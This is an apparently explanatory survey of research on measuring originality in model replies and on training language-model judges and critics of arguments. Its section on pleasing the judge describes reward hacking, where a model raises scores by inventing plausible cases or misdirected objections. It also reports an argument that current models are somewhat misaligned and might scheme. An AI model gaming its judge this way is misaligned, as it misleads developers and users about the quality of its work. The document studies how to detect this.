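| Facts kept | Document's average score | Pairs in which the document scores lower | Difference detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
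| 10 | −1.60 | 95% | Yes |
| 8 | −1.48 | 86% | Yes |
| 6 | −1.36 | 72% | Yes |
| 5 | −1.30 | 64% | Yes |
| 4 | −1.24 | 55% | No |

The program stops with four facts left, so the result is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. A document gets 0 if the test can't distinguish it from the reference even with all ten facts, and 1 if the test can distinguish the two until the last fact is removed.

A real article about the arrest of six Venezuelan officials scored 0.7. The program deleted seven of the ten facts in one list, mostly about who was arrested where and what relatives and the United Nations demanded. It kept three: the authorities had arrested six officers, President Maduro denied holding political prisoners, and he blamed the opposition for violence. A model could have guessed most of this from the headline.

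Sharma, Joachims and Dean tested 100 news articles with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The median score was 0.7 for human articles and 0.0 for articles that Llama wrote from the same headlines. Translating the human articles into German and back hardly affected the result. A stronger model would probably predict more of the human articles' content, so the 0.7 depends on the model. It also depends on the number of reconstructions, because a larger sample lets the test detect smaller differences and so delays the stopping point.

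The results for argumentative writing are weaker. For 200 peer reviews and 200 school essays, the researchers published average curves showing how scores changed as content was removed, but not the medians they gave for news. With a simple method that shortened the text instead of listing facts, Llama's own documents scored differently from all the other text in both collections, including another model's, which could reflect a difference in style. With the stricter fact lists, the essays showed a pattern similar to the news articles, with the other model's text scoring between Llama's and the human writers'. The essays scored lower than the news articles, which the researchers attribute to pupils using fewer little-known facts.

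Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, proposed a simpler measure. Let *x* be what a person gave the model and *y* the text that came out. The information in *y*, written I(*y*), is −log P(*y*), so improbable texts contain more of it. Knowing *x* usually makes *y* less surprising, and the reduction, I(*x*; *y*) = I(*y*) − I(*y* | *x*), is the mutual information. The person's contribution is

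I(*x*; *y*) / I(*y*).

If a text contains 500 bits of information by itself and 200 when the model is given the person's notes, the notes contributed 300 of the 500 bits, or 60%.

Xie and colleagues tested their measure of human contribution on 1,500 pairs of texts. Annotators agreed with it about which text had the larger human contribution in 95.93% of pairs, but the test excluded pairs with scores within 0.1 of each other, so it did not cover close cases. When the person's input is unknown, Xie and colleagues estimate the minimum contribution from the finished text. Annotators agreed with this estimate in 92.87% of the same pairs.

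Sharma, Joachims and Dean object that this estimate depends only on how surprising the text's own wording is, so an unusual style can inflate it. They also object to measuring surprise without any task description, since even a minimal request names a task. The ratio could still be adapted to detect echoing, with the position text as *x* and the reply as *y*. An echo would score high because the position text makes it easy to predict. But the position text would also make a new objection to free buses easier to predict, because it identifies the subject, so the ratio would count part of that objection as borrowed.

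### Scoring a model's reply

Sharma, Joachims and Dean designed their method to measure what a human author contributed, and they did not test it on replies from a chat model. If it were used to score such a reply, the task description would be the position text and a request to respond, and the reference would be a reply that the baseline model wrote from that description. A high score would mean that the chat model's reply contained points the baseline model was unlikely to make.

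The difficulty is choosing a baseline. If the model under test also writes the reference, its replies score near zero by construction, as Llama's articles did. They would still score near zero however good they became, because the reference would improve too. The baseline therefore has to be an earlier version of the model, or one without the training meant to make it contribute more, and it has to stay the same throughout the comparison.

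Scoring one model's articles against a different model can inflate the score. Sharma, Joachims and Dean scored a whole collection of Qwen's articles against Llama and got 0.5, although Qwen had received only the headlines. Llama's own articles scored 0.6 after a program had paraphrased them to disguise their origin. Some of this is leftover style. Stricter fact extraction reduced the gap between Llama's articles and the disguised versions by 72%, but didn't close it. A developer would need a control, such as a model with the same amount of training on something unrelated, to find out how much of a score reflects mere difference from the baseline.

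For arguments, the program would also have to extract each claim together with its reasons and exceptions. For news, it records each fact as a subject, an action and an object, with any number, date or quotation, which leaves no place for "unless" or "because". If a reply limits free travel to routes with spare seats, the program could extract one fact about free travel and another about seats, and lose the condition.

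### Combining novelty with merit

Suppose a reply says that the city's contract with the bus company forbids free travel until 2031. The position text doesn't mention this and no ordinary reply would, so it counts as new against either baseline. If the model made it up, the author is worse off than with an echo. Particular names and dates are hard to predict, so a reward for novelty alone would encourage a model to invent them. An irrelevant remark about the colour of the buses could also earn credit. Sharma, Joachims and Dean say that the "value" in their title doesn't mean merit, and Kim, Chang and colleagues likewise say that calling an argument unique doesn't mean it has merit.

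Lai's debates show that novelty can increase without a clear gain in quality. In one version, the models received an extra instruction to introduce something new in every turn. Similarity to earlier arguments fell by about the same amount in English and Chinese. On a ten-point scale, a judge model's ratings of final argument quality rose by 0.76 in English but only 0.27 in Chinese, and the Chinese increase was not statistically significant.

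Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, measured both novelty and merit. They had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers, most of them in *Nature Communications*. The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated significance only for correct criticisms, and judged whether the evidence was sufficient only for those with some significance. On a composite of the three ratings, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About 26% of the issues that AI reviewers raised were ones no human had raised. To find the share that was both new and good, one has to rate each new criticism. Unusual criticisms may be wrong more often than common ones, so multiplying 60% by 26% would not give that share.

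The same applies to a training reward. If a developer adds a novelty score to a merit score, an invented contract can still receive some reward for being new. If she multiplies the two scores for each claim, a false or irrelevant claim receives none. LMCA's overall score could serve as the merit score, though only for critiques.

Multiplying also gives no credit to a sound point that every model makes. But the warning about crowding is useful to the woman arguing for free buses if she hasn't thought of it, even if every model would raise it. A reward meant to help her should go only to claims that her text doesn't already make, with a bonus for claims that other models rarely make.

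## Can a language model do the judging?

Reinforcement learning requires ratings far faster than experts can supply them. In a hypothetical training run, a developer has 500 position texts, has a model write eight critiques of each, and goes through the set 20 times. At ten minutes per critique, one expert would need over 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work, to rate all 80,000 critiques. LMCA has 2,140 ratings. A judge model therefore has to provide nearly all the scores, and the experts' ratings are only enough to train and check it.

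### Models against experts in 2025

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues had about 40 models rate LMCA's critiques using a simple prompt with no examples. They compared the models' ratings with Cooper's own, using the weighted ranking error on 856 pairs of critiques. A judge that guesses orders half of the pairs wrongly and has an error of 0.173, so a judge that is always wrong should have an error of 0.346. Dividing a model's error by 0.346 gives the share of comparisons it got wrong, with large differences in quality counting for more.

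| Judge | Ranking error | Weighted share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 23% |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 42% |
| Random guessing | 0.173 | 50% |

The margins of error for the top three are about 0.016 to 0.018, so their order is uncertain. It is clearer that newer and bigger models generally judged better than older and smaller ones from the same company. Cooper and colleagues had thought this pattern might not hold, because a company's training models more heavily to please users could make them worse judges, and safety training could make them reluctant to question widely accepted ideas.

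GPT-5 still matched Cooper's ratings much less closely than a second expert did. On the critiques that Cooper and Oesterheld both rated, GPT-5's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.208 on the custom loss, while Oesterheld's differed by 0.139.

A judge can also rank critiques well and still give them the wrong scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a much lower ranking error than GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest model of that generation (0.115 against 0.152), but did slightly worse on the custom loss, which compares the scores themselves (0.319 against 0.312). Ranking matters more for training. If a judge adds 0.3 to every critique's score, the better critiques still score higher than the worse ones. But overrating one kind of critique is harmful, because a model can then get higher scores by writing that kind.

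Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, made little difference at the time. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without it. The reasoning version had a lower error in six pairs, a higher one in three and the same in one, and most of the differences were small. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess was that companies had trained this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and that it did not carry over to philosophy.

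Claude Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia shows that a judge can write a long analysis without doing the necessary thinking. The critique's objection was that the premise reporting her belief already contained an "ought". Opus 4 correctly wrote that this premise "describes what someone believes", and the objection fails for that reason. But it then wrote that the premise contained a hidden moral claim anyway, and called the critique "focused" and "devastating". Cooper and colleagues regard this as a fairly typical failure. Worked examples made a model reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes, but not all.

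### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The most recent scores come from the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues launched with Anthropic in August 2026. It combines three tests.

| Test | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | How closely a model's ratings of critiques follow the experts' |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent with one another |
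| DTBench capabilities | 20% | Whether a model can answer 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory |

ACCoRD asks separate copies of a model for related judgements. For example, if one copy gives a 30% probability that A is true and another gives 40% that A and B are both true, the model is inconsistent, because two claims together can't be more likely than either alone. The index uses 567 such checks, which the team selected and approved from nearly 14,000 that a model wrote. DTBench covers an unusual branch of decision theory, about choices where somebody can reliably predict what the model will do or where the model is dealing with near copies of itself.

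An index score of 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to the highest possible score on every test. The team doesn't expect any model to reach 100, because LMCA has a ceiling of about 85. A model that reached that ceiling and got full marks on the other two tests would score about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). On 10 August 2026, the highest-scoring model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with 73.6 ± 2.1.

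That figure only partly measures how well Opus 5 judges arguments, since the other two tests carry two fifths of the weight. Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, because it would have needed that to reach 73.6 even with full marks on the other two. Leading models were already close to the maximum score on DTBench, where Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly, but well below it on LMCA and ACCoRD.

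General ability also predicted index scores less reliably than it had in 2025. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each led its company's models on many outside benchmarks but scored lower on the index than another model from the same company. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues used that trend to estimate loosely that models would begin to reach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. Companies have released stronger models since the August scores, so the gap has probably narrowed.

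The team wants to speed this progress up because developers can train models most easily where a program can check the result, and much AI safety work can't be checked this way. williawa (2026) argues in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that speeding it up is a mistake. In williawa's view, current models are already somewhat misaligned, and their weakness in philosophical reasoning is a large part of what keeps them from scheming, or secretly working against their developers. Supporters of the agenda accept that better reasoning could encourage scheming, but expect the benefit to safety research to outweigh that risk.

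### Training a judge on the ratings

The leading models are expensive to use as judges. They write out an analysis before each rating, and because the analysis varies from run to run, a developer has to average several ratings to get a stable one. Training a cheaper model to write such analyses would require good examples, but LMCA contains few comments from its raters, and an expert takes much longer to write out a complete line of reasoning than to give a score.

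*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a way around both problems. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The researchers changed the prompt to ask for a single digit from 0 to 9, then averaged the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities, instead of letting the model write one. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to the digit 2, 30% to 3 and 10% to 7. The average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.8, or about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model runs once per critique, and the same critique always gets the same score.

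Skipping the analysis only slightly increased the ranking error of Qwen 3.6-27B, the model the researchers planned to train. On a small test, its error averaged 0.108 over three attempts when it answered with a single digit and 0.100 when it wrote out its reasoning. Reasoning helped the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 more, reducing its error from 0.065 to 0.050. The researchers could not read Opus's probabilities, so they asked for a rating from 0 to 99 without extended thinking and averaged eight answers. These findings are consistent with the 2025 result, which compared some reasoning with more reasoning, since the models without extended reasoning still wrote out an analysis, as Opus 4 did for Aunt Dahlia.

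The next step was to train Qwen on the experts' scores. An obvious method would adjust the model until its average digit matched the expert's rating, but a model can get the right average for bad reasons. If the expert gives 0.5, a model that puts half of its probability on 0 and half on 9 has a perfect average, although it has only learned that the critique is either worthless or superb. The researchers instead gave the model a target for all ten digits, in the shape of a bell curve (a Gaussian) around the expert's rating. If digit *k* stands for a rating of *k*/9 and the expert's rating is *r*, the target probability has the form

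*q*(*k*) ∝ exp(−(*k* − 9*r*)² / 2σ²),

where σ sets the width of the curve. Training then minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ *q*(*k*) log *p*(*k*), in which *p*(*k*) is the probability the model gives to each digit. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

An expert rating of 0.67, for example, corresponds to the digit 6. With a width of one digit (chosen here for illustration), the target is about 40% for 6, 24% each for 5 and 7, 5% each for 4 and 8, and almost nothing for the rest. The penalty is small if the model favours 7 and large if it favours 0. This suits uncertain ratings, since the expert might well have given 0.7 or 0.6 on another day.

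The researchers trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, without changing Qwen's own parameters. They split the data into training and test sets in five different ways and made three passes through each training set. The trained judge had a lower error than the original model on all five test sets. On average, it closed about half of the gap to Opus 4.8, and it often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

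Three training passes were too few. On one of the five splits, the researchers trained for twelve passes and set aside a quarter of the training texts to monitor progress. They also tested each version on critiques translated into Mandarin.

| Ranking error on one split | Before training | Three passes | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

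The longer run halved the error in English, although it used only 262 critiques and the shorter run used 343. An expert who spent ten minutes on each critique could rate 262 of them in about 44 hours. The result needs repeating on the other four splits, but it suggests that a lack of ratings is not the main obstacle to building a judge like this one.

Qwen probably didn't learn much philosophy from 262 ratings. The researchers conclude that the model could already largely assess these arguments and that training brought the ability out. If so, the ratings mostly taught it which of the features it could already detect in a critique matter to the experts. A less welcome possibility is that it learned what weak critiques in LMCA tend to look like.

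### What besides merit raises a score?

Most of the improvement came from critiques that the experts considered almost worthless. On one test set, 100 critiques had an expert rating of 0.1 or less, and language models had written 58 of them. Before training, Qwen gave these 58 an average score of 0.72 and scored 29% of them at 0.9 or above. It gave the 42 written by people an average of 0.62 and scored 10% of them that high. After training, it scored none of the 100 that high.

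Qwen's original scores would have made a bad reward. A model could have received 0.72 on average for critiques that refuted nothing, and more for writing like a language model than for writing like a person. One explanation is that Qwen gave higher scores to fluent, confident prose. Another is that the team had picked some of LMCA's model-written critiques because other judge models rated them highly, so they may be unusually likely to mislead any judge. The researchers consider this selection fairly weak, and nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen specifically. The counts are also small, since 29% of 58 is about 17 critiques and 10% of 42 is about four. To separate the two explanations, one could take a random sample of critiques by models and by people, match them on the experts' scores, and compare Qwen's ratings. The existing comparison also covers model-written text in general, so it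 can't show whether a judge favours its own writing over another model's.

Qwen's improvement from training on the experts' ratings held up on reworded critiques, so it had not simply memorised the phrasing of bad ones. Results in Mandarin were mixed. On two of the five splits, the judge did worse after three training passes than before training. The researchers tried twelve passes only on a split where three had already helped in Mandarin, so the longer run doesn't show whether more training would fix the two splits where the judge got worse.

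Rewording barely changed the scores, even before training, so a writer can't raise its score much by rephrasing. But the untrained Qwen was just as consistent while giving high marks to worthless critiques, so stable scores aren't necessarily accurate.

A paraphrase also preserves much besides the reasoning, such as the order, number and specificity of the points and the rough length of the text. Length is a particular worry with LMCA because the long critiques that Cooper and colleagues wrote themselves are almost always strong. A judge trained on the ratings could learn to treat length as a good sign, and neither rewording nor translation would expose this. A better test would be to pad good critiques with empty sentences, shorten bad ones, and see whether the scores change. Rewording also does little to test whether the judge rewards fluency if the new version reads as smoothly as the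 old one. Testing for that would require making a strong critique clumsy without damaging its argument.

The two critiques about Aunt Dahlia suggest an even stricter test. They begin with almost the same words, but one is worthless and the other refutes the argument completely. A judge that relied only on style would score them about equally. But the successful critique is about three times as long, so a judge that favoured length could choose it without assessing the reasoning. Researchers could use a few hundred such pairs, matched for length, to measure how much a judge relies on the reasoning alone, though writing them would take about as much skill as rating them.

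Judge models may also share preferences unrelated to style. The six evaluators in *Argument Collapse* favoured common arguments over unusual ones, and LMCA's ratings would correct this only to the extent that its experts had scored unusual objections highly.

### From judging to arguing

So far, the judge has scored critiques that experts had already rated. To train or test a writer, it has to score new ones. Cooper and colleagues describe a method that uses the old ratings as a guide. Suppose a position text has three critiques with expert ratings, and model A writes a fourth. Model B receives the rubric, the text, and the three earlier critiques with their scores, and then rates the new one. LMCA then tests how well model A argues as well as how well model B judges. Cooper and colleagues say that these ratings are fairly accurate, but they give no figure in their announcement. The index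 doesn't yet include a score for arguing, though they hope to add one.

The earlier ratings probably help because they show how the experts resolve questions that the rubric leaves open. Much of the experts' disagreement in LMCA was about how to read the position text and what its author had already taken into account. If three critiques of the free-bus argument came with scores, and a vague warning about costs had received 0.05, model B could infer that the experts assume the author knows about the costs, and how much credit they give a partial objection.

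The method works less well where the rated critiques are few or all poor, as they are for many LMCA texts. Three critiques rated near zero show what the experts reject, but little about what they would rate 0.8. A new critique is also harder to score when it makes a completely different point from the examples, and the most useful critiques often do.

If models A and B are the same or closely related, they may also share mistakes. Opus 4, for example, treated a report of someone's moral belief as containing a moral claim. A model that makes this mistake could easily raise an objection based on it when writing a critique and then give that objection 0.9 when judging. Rated examples can correct this only if one of them happens to expose the same mistake. Using models from different companies may help, but the untrained Qwen's high scores for other models' worthless critiques suggest that many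 models make similar mistakes.

Most users' arguments have no rated critiques. A judge trained the way Qwen was doesn't need them, so a developer could use it on any text a user brings. However, it would have the same limits as the ratings it was trained on, and it would give no credit for extending an argument.

### When a model learns to please the judge

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* stops before the most important step, which is training a model to write critiques that the judge scores highly and then checking whether the critiques are better. The researchers call this a natural next step and expect a major challenge to be *reward hacking*, where a model earns high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the judge instead of doing the task well.

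The result on worthless critiques is encouraging but gives limited protection. A judge that gives none of 100 such critiques a score of 0.9 or more could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, give that score to up to 3% of similar critiques. The people and models that wrote those 100 were also not optimizing for this judge's scores.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the critiques the model writes about some text misleads the judge and scores 0.9, while the rest score 0.1. As with agreement in preference training, reinforcement learning at its optimum multiplies the odds of a higher-scoring kind of reply by e^(difference in reward/β), where β is again the weight of the penalty for drift. With β at 0.1, the factor is e^(0.8/0.1), or about 3,000, so the misleading critiques would grow from 0.1% of the model's critiques to about 75%.

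The outcome is very different if the model can already write good critiques of the text. Say that 5% of its critiques are strong and also earn 0.9. Training multiplies the shares of strong and misleading critiques by the same factor, and the model ends up writing strong ones 97% of the time and misleading ones 2% of the time. So the risk depends less on how often the judge is fooled than on whether the model starts out more likely to write a strong critique than a misleading one. The risk is greatest on hard texts, and on position texts that are largely right, where no strong critique exists and only a misleading one can earn a high score.

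Since rewording hardly changes the judge's scores, any tricks for raising them would probably concern content. A model could invent a plausible case, such as a city where free buses failed, and a judge that reads only the text and the critique can't check it. The model could also raise an objection that is valid against a slightly different position from the one in the text. A developer could instead reward critiques that lead to better answers, but for an argument like the one about free buses, somebody still has to judge which answer is better.

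Developers can detect such tricks by continuing to ask experts. A developer could save the model at ten points during training, take 50 critiques from each, and have experts rate them without knowing which version wrote them. If the judge's scores rise and the experts' don't, the model is learning to raise its scores without writing better critiques. At ten minutes each, the 500 ratings would take about 83 hours. The developer could then add the critiques the judge overrated to the judge's training data and start again, though the next model may learn different tricks.

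## Does training on critiques produce better critics?

Researchers were training *critics*, models that write critiques, well before LMCA supplied expert ratings of critiques. Their methods differ mainly in the source of the training signal, which can be critiques written by people or other models, planted flaws, the improvement in a text after revision, or the structure of arguments. Most of these methods have produced better critics, but the clearest gains are in mathematics and code, where an answer key or a program can show whether a flaw is real.

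### Imitating written critiques

The simplest method is to collect critiques and train a model to write similar ones. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI did this with summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Paid workers wrote more than 6,000 questions about some 2,000 stories and articles, each asking for a summary of one aspect of the text. The researchers trained a model to write the summaries, had workers critique them, and then trained a new model to write both summaries and critiques. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

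To find out whether the model's critiques were useful, the researchers asked workers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Workers who also saw eight of the model's critiques listed about 50% more flaws than those who saw none. They might have accepted bad suggestions, so the researchers also used summaries that people had written to mislead, each with a flaw that its writer had recorded. Workers found the recorded flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted workers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted workers', so the extra critiques were about as good as the rest.

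Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions. The trained model's critiques were helpful more often than those of a general chat model built from the same base, but still much less often than critiques by people. Saunders and colleagues also compared the model's ability to name a flaw in a summary with its ability to judge whether the summary had one. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two narrowed as models grew. Other kinds of training may therefore help, because a model may already have knowledge that is missing from its critiques.

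Human critiques are expensive, so later researchers often used a single strong model, such as GPT-4, to write the examples. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, point out that these critiques contain mistakes, which the new critic learns. A critic trained on Claude Opus 4's analysis of Aunt Dahlia, for example, would learn to mistake a report of somebody's belief for a moral claim. Their method, MultiCritique, collects critiques of the same answer from several models, assesses them in detail and combines the good parts into one training example. A second stage uses reinforcement learning on pairs of critiques, ranked by how much each helps a model revise the answer.

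The preprint of *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) reports that the resulting 7-billion-parameter critic scored 75.7 on CriticBench, a test of critiquing, compared with 78.8 for GPT-4 and an average of 55.6 for other models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning added 6.3 points on a second test, CriticEval, but only 0.5 on CriticBench, so most of the critic's strength there came from imitation or from the original model. Pooling feedback from several models is more likely to remove a mistake that only one of them makes than a mistake they all make.

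### Rewarding critics for finding known flaws

A model can imitate the form of a good critique without identifying a real flaw. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT on computer code that ChatGPT had written for users. The code contained flaws whose locations were already known.

1. A contractor edits the code to insert a subtle bug and describes the bug as if reporting it in a review.
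2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor compares three critiques by models with the description from step 1. The ratings cover whether each critique caught the bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it invented problems or raised trivial ones, and how good it was overall.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings, and a model from the GPT-4 family learns to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

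For comparison, other contractors reviewed code themselves. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. Raters preferred models' critiques to these reviews more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs and 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's own mistakes. McAleese and colleagues estimate that without this training, a model would have needed about 30 times as much computation in pre-training to catch planted bugs as often as CriticGPT did.

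Critics trained only on ratings of critiques of unaltered code did much worse in automated tests than critics whose training included code with planted bugs. Raters agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for, and the researchers suspect that this produced a worse reward model. Contested arguments are like unaltered code in that raters have no list of what is wrong with them.

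The critics that caught more bugs also invented more. McAleese and colleagues managed this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised.

If critique A scores 1.0 and criticises two passages, while critique B scores 0.4 and criticises five, the choice between them depends on λ, the bonus added for each criticised passage. When λ is 0.1, A has the higher total, 1.2 to 0.9. When λ is 0.3, B does, 1.9 to 1.6. A higher λ therefore selects longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but include more false ones. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did and reported fewer false ones, a better result than either setting could achieve alone.

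Developers could plant flaws in arguments too. If an author proposed free buses only on routes with spare seats, a developer could delete that condition and reward a critic for restoring it. The critic would then get credit for a qualification, which LMCA's ratings largely fail to give. But it would practise finding conditions that authors had already thought of, which may be easier to find than the ones authors miss. McAleese and colleagues have the same worry about code, since planted bugs differ considerably from the mistakes models make on their own.

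### Rewarding critics for improving the answer

Planting flaws takes skilled people. A cheaper method has a second model, the *actor*, revise its answer using the critique, and rewards the critic if the revision is better. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) call their version Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization. The critic writes four critiques of each answer, and the actor writes five revisions for each critique. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares every revision with the original twice, once in each order. Each comparison scores 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The average of the ten scores is the *critique utility*. For example, a critique with seven wins, two ties and one loss has a utility of (7 + 1) / 10 = 0.8.

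Training then makes critiques with a higher utility more likely, by the same rule as in preference training.

Yu and colleagues used 10,000 prompts covering dialogue, summaries, factual questions, mathematics and code. They trained five critics of 7 to 13 billion parameters and compared each with its untrained version and with a version trained on the judge's direct preferences between critiques, without any revising. GPT-4 was the judge in the main test. The best critic, built on Llama 3 8B, had an average utility of 84.3% after training, up from 75.8% before, while the version trained on direct preferences had 72.9%.

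Those figures overstate what the critiques contributed, because GPT-4 preferred the revision 72.6% of the time when the actor revised without a critique. The trained critic therefore added about 12 percentage points. Results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, are easier to interpret. The actors answered 42% correctly at first and 54% after revising on their own. They reached 58% with critiques from the untrained Llama 3 8B and 71% with critiques from the trained version.

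The direct-preference critics suggest that using a judge's ratings of critiques as the reward is risky. People who compared the critics said that these ones often wrote fuller analyses but gave vaguer suggestions, and sometimes criticised the wrong thing. However, the judge had no training on expert ratings, so one trained on LMCA might give a better signal.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to say whether an actor's answer is correct and then suggest how to fix it. They worked on mathematics, so an answer key replaced the judge. When they rewarded the critic only for its effect on the actor's answer, it did not get reliably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the reward, it either approved too many answers or objected to too many.

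An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose an actor gets 66 of 100 problems right, and the critic cannot distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. The actor keeps its 66 right answers if the critic approves everything. If the critic objects to everything, the actor corrects 30% of its wrong answers but changes 20% of its right answers to wrong ones, which leaves about 63 right.

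| Reward | Critic approves everything | Critic objects to everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each correct final answer | 66 | 63 |
| 1 for each corrected answer, 0.2 for each right answer kept | 13 | 21 |

Xi and colleagues trained critics with both rewards. The first, which favours approval, produced an overcautious critic, and the second, which favours objection, produced an overaggressive one. A critic that could recognise wrong answers would score higher under either reward, but the training signal for this skill is weak. For instance, a critic that wrongly rejects a correct answer still receives the full reward if the actor ignores the critique.

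Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't, whatever the actor does next. In the second, it is the revised answer that matters most, and the reward becomes

*r* = *r*_refine + β₁ × *r*_verdict − β₂ × drift,

where *r*_refine is 1 if the revised answer is correct, *r*_verdict is the reward from the first stage, and drift measures how far the critic has moved from where that stage left it. The last two terms keep the critic from losing its ability to judge answers while it learns to give useful advice.

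The researchers first trained the critics on 6,000 critiques by a small Qwen model, keeping only critiques that had led to correct revisions. The table gives results for a critic and an actor both built on Qwen2.5-7B. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards only the outcome of the revision.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Correct verdicts (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% | – |
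| Imitation only | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% | 71.9% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% | 75.5% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 84.6% |

Xi and colleagues report an average gain of 9.02 percentage points over using no critic and 3.9 points over CTRL. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice problems, the critic trained only by imitation made the actor worse.

Both training stages contributed. With a smaller critic on MATH, the actor's accuracy was 48.6% after the full training, 47.6% without the first stage and 45.9% without the second. Keeping both stages but removing the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second lowered accuracy to 47.3% and the share of correct verdicts from 82.8% to 77.7%.

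The critic judged answers much less accurately on unfamiliar problems. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions not used in training, a stronger actor answered only 21.6% correctly. The imitation critic's verdicts were right 24% of the time, little better than approving every answer. Critique-RL raised this to 51%, but the critic still approved many wrong answers, and rejecting every answer would have been right 78% of the time. The critic's advice also helped strong actors less. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters improved from 79.1% to 80.3% on a set of MATH problems. All of these models are small or old by current standards, and the results don't show how much the same training would add to a leading model.

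### Training on the structure of arguments

Another approach teaches a model to analyse arguments before asking it to judge them. Students of critical thinking often start by *reconstructing* an argument, which means listing its premises, including the unstated ones, and showing how they lead to the conclusion. A reconstruction of the bus-fare text would have to include the unstated premise that the fare, not a shortage of buses, keeps poor residents from travelling. The critique about poorly served districts attacks that premise.

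*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAR, a system that reconstructs arguments automatically. A language model first checks the argument for fallacies, then writes out its premises and conclusion and translates them into formal logic. A separate program tests whether the premises imply the conclusion and removes any premises that aren't needed. The model then translates the result back into English, and a judge model checks that the reconstruction is accurate and includes every necessary premise but no superfluous ones. If any check fails, the system tries again.

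Few everyday arguments are strictly valid, so GAAR may add a premise of the form "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true", which lets almost any argument pass the logical test. Passing means that the conclusion follows from the reconstructed premises, but a critic still has to ask whether the added premise is believable.

The researchers ran GAAR with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, newspaper debates, other collections and language models. The resulting dataset, Arguinas, averages eight premises per argument, about 41% of them unstated. They trained small Qwen models first on Arguinas and then on seven critical thinking tasks. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter model trained on both with the same model trained only on the tasks. Scores are percentages, either accuracy or F1.

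| Task | Task training only | Arguinas first |
|---|---|---|
| Argument quality (Webis-ArgQuality-20) | 35.0 | 37.8 |
| Argument quality (UKPConvArg2) | 92.5 | 92.9 |
| Argument quality (Webis-CMV-20) | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| Novelty of an argument | 53.1 | 53.4 |
| Identifying an unstated premise | 91.7 | 92.6 |
| Legal argument | 54.7 | 62.9 |
| Logical reasoning | 84.5 | 85.4 |

Training on the Arguinas dataset improved scores on every task, but six of the seven gains were below four points. The large gain on legal argument doesn't depend much on Arguinas, since training on two older reconstruction datasets brought that score above 61. The gain on novelty, the task closest to telling whether a response extends an argument or just repeats it, was negligible.

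In one comparison, Ryu and colleagues replaced the reconstructions with ordinary prose analyses of the same arguments, written by a large Qwen model at about the same length, and trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate these analyses. The model then did worse on six of the seven tasks than it did without extra training. Fluent commentary on arguments may therefore be poor training material, even in large amounts.

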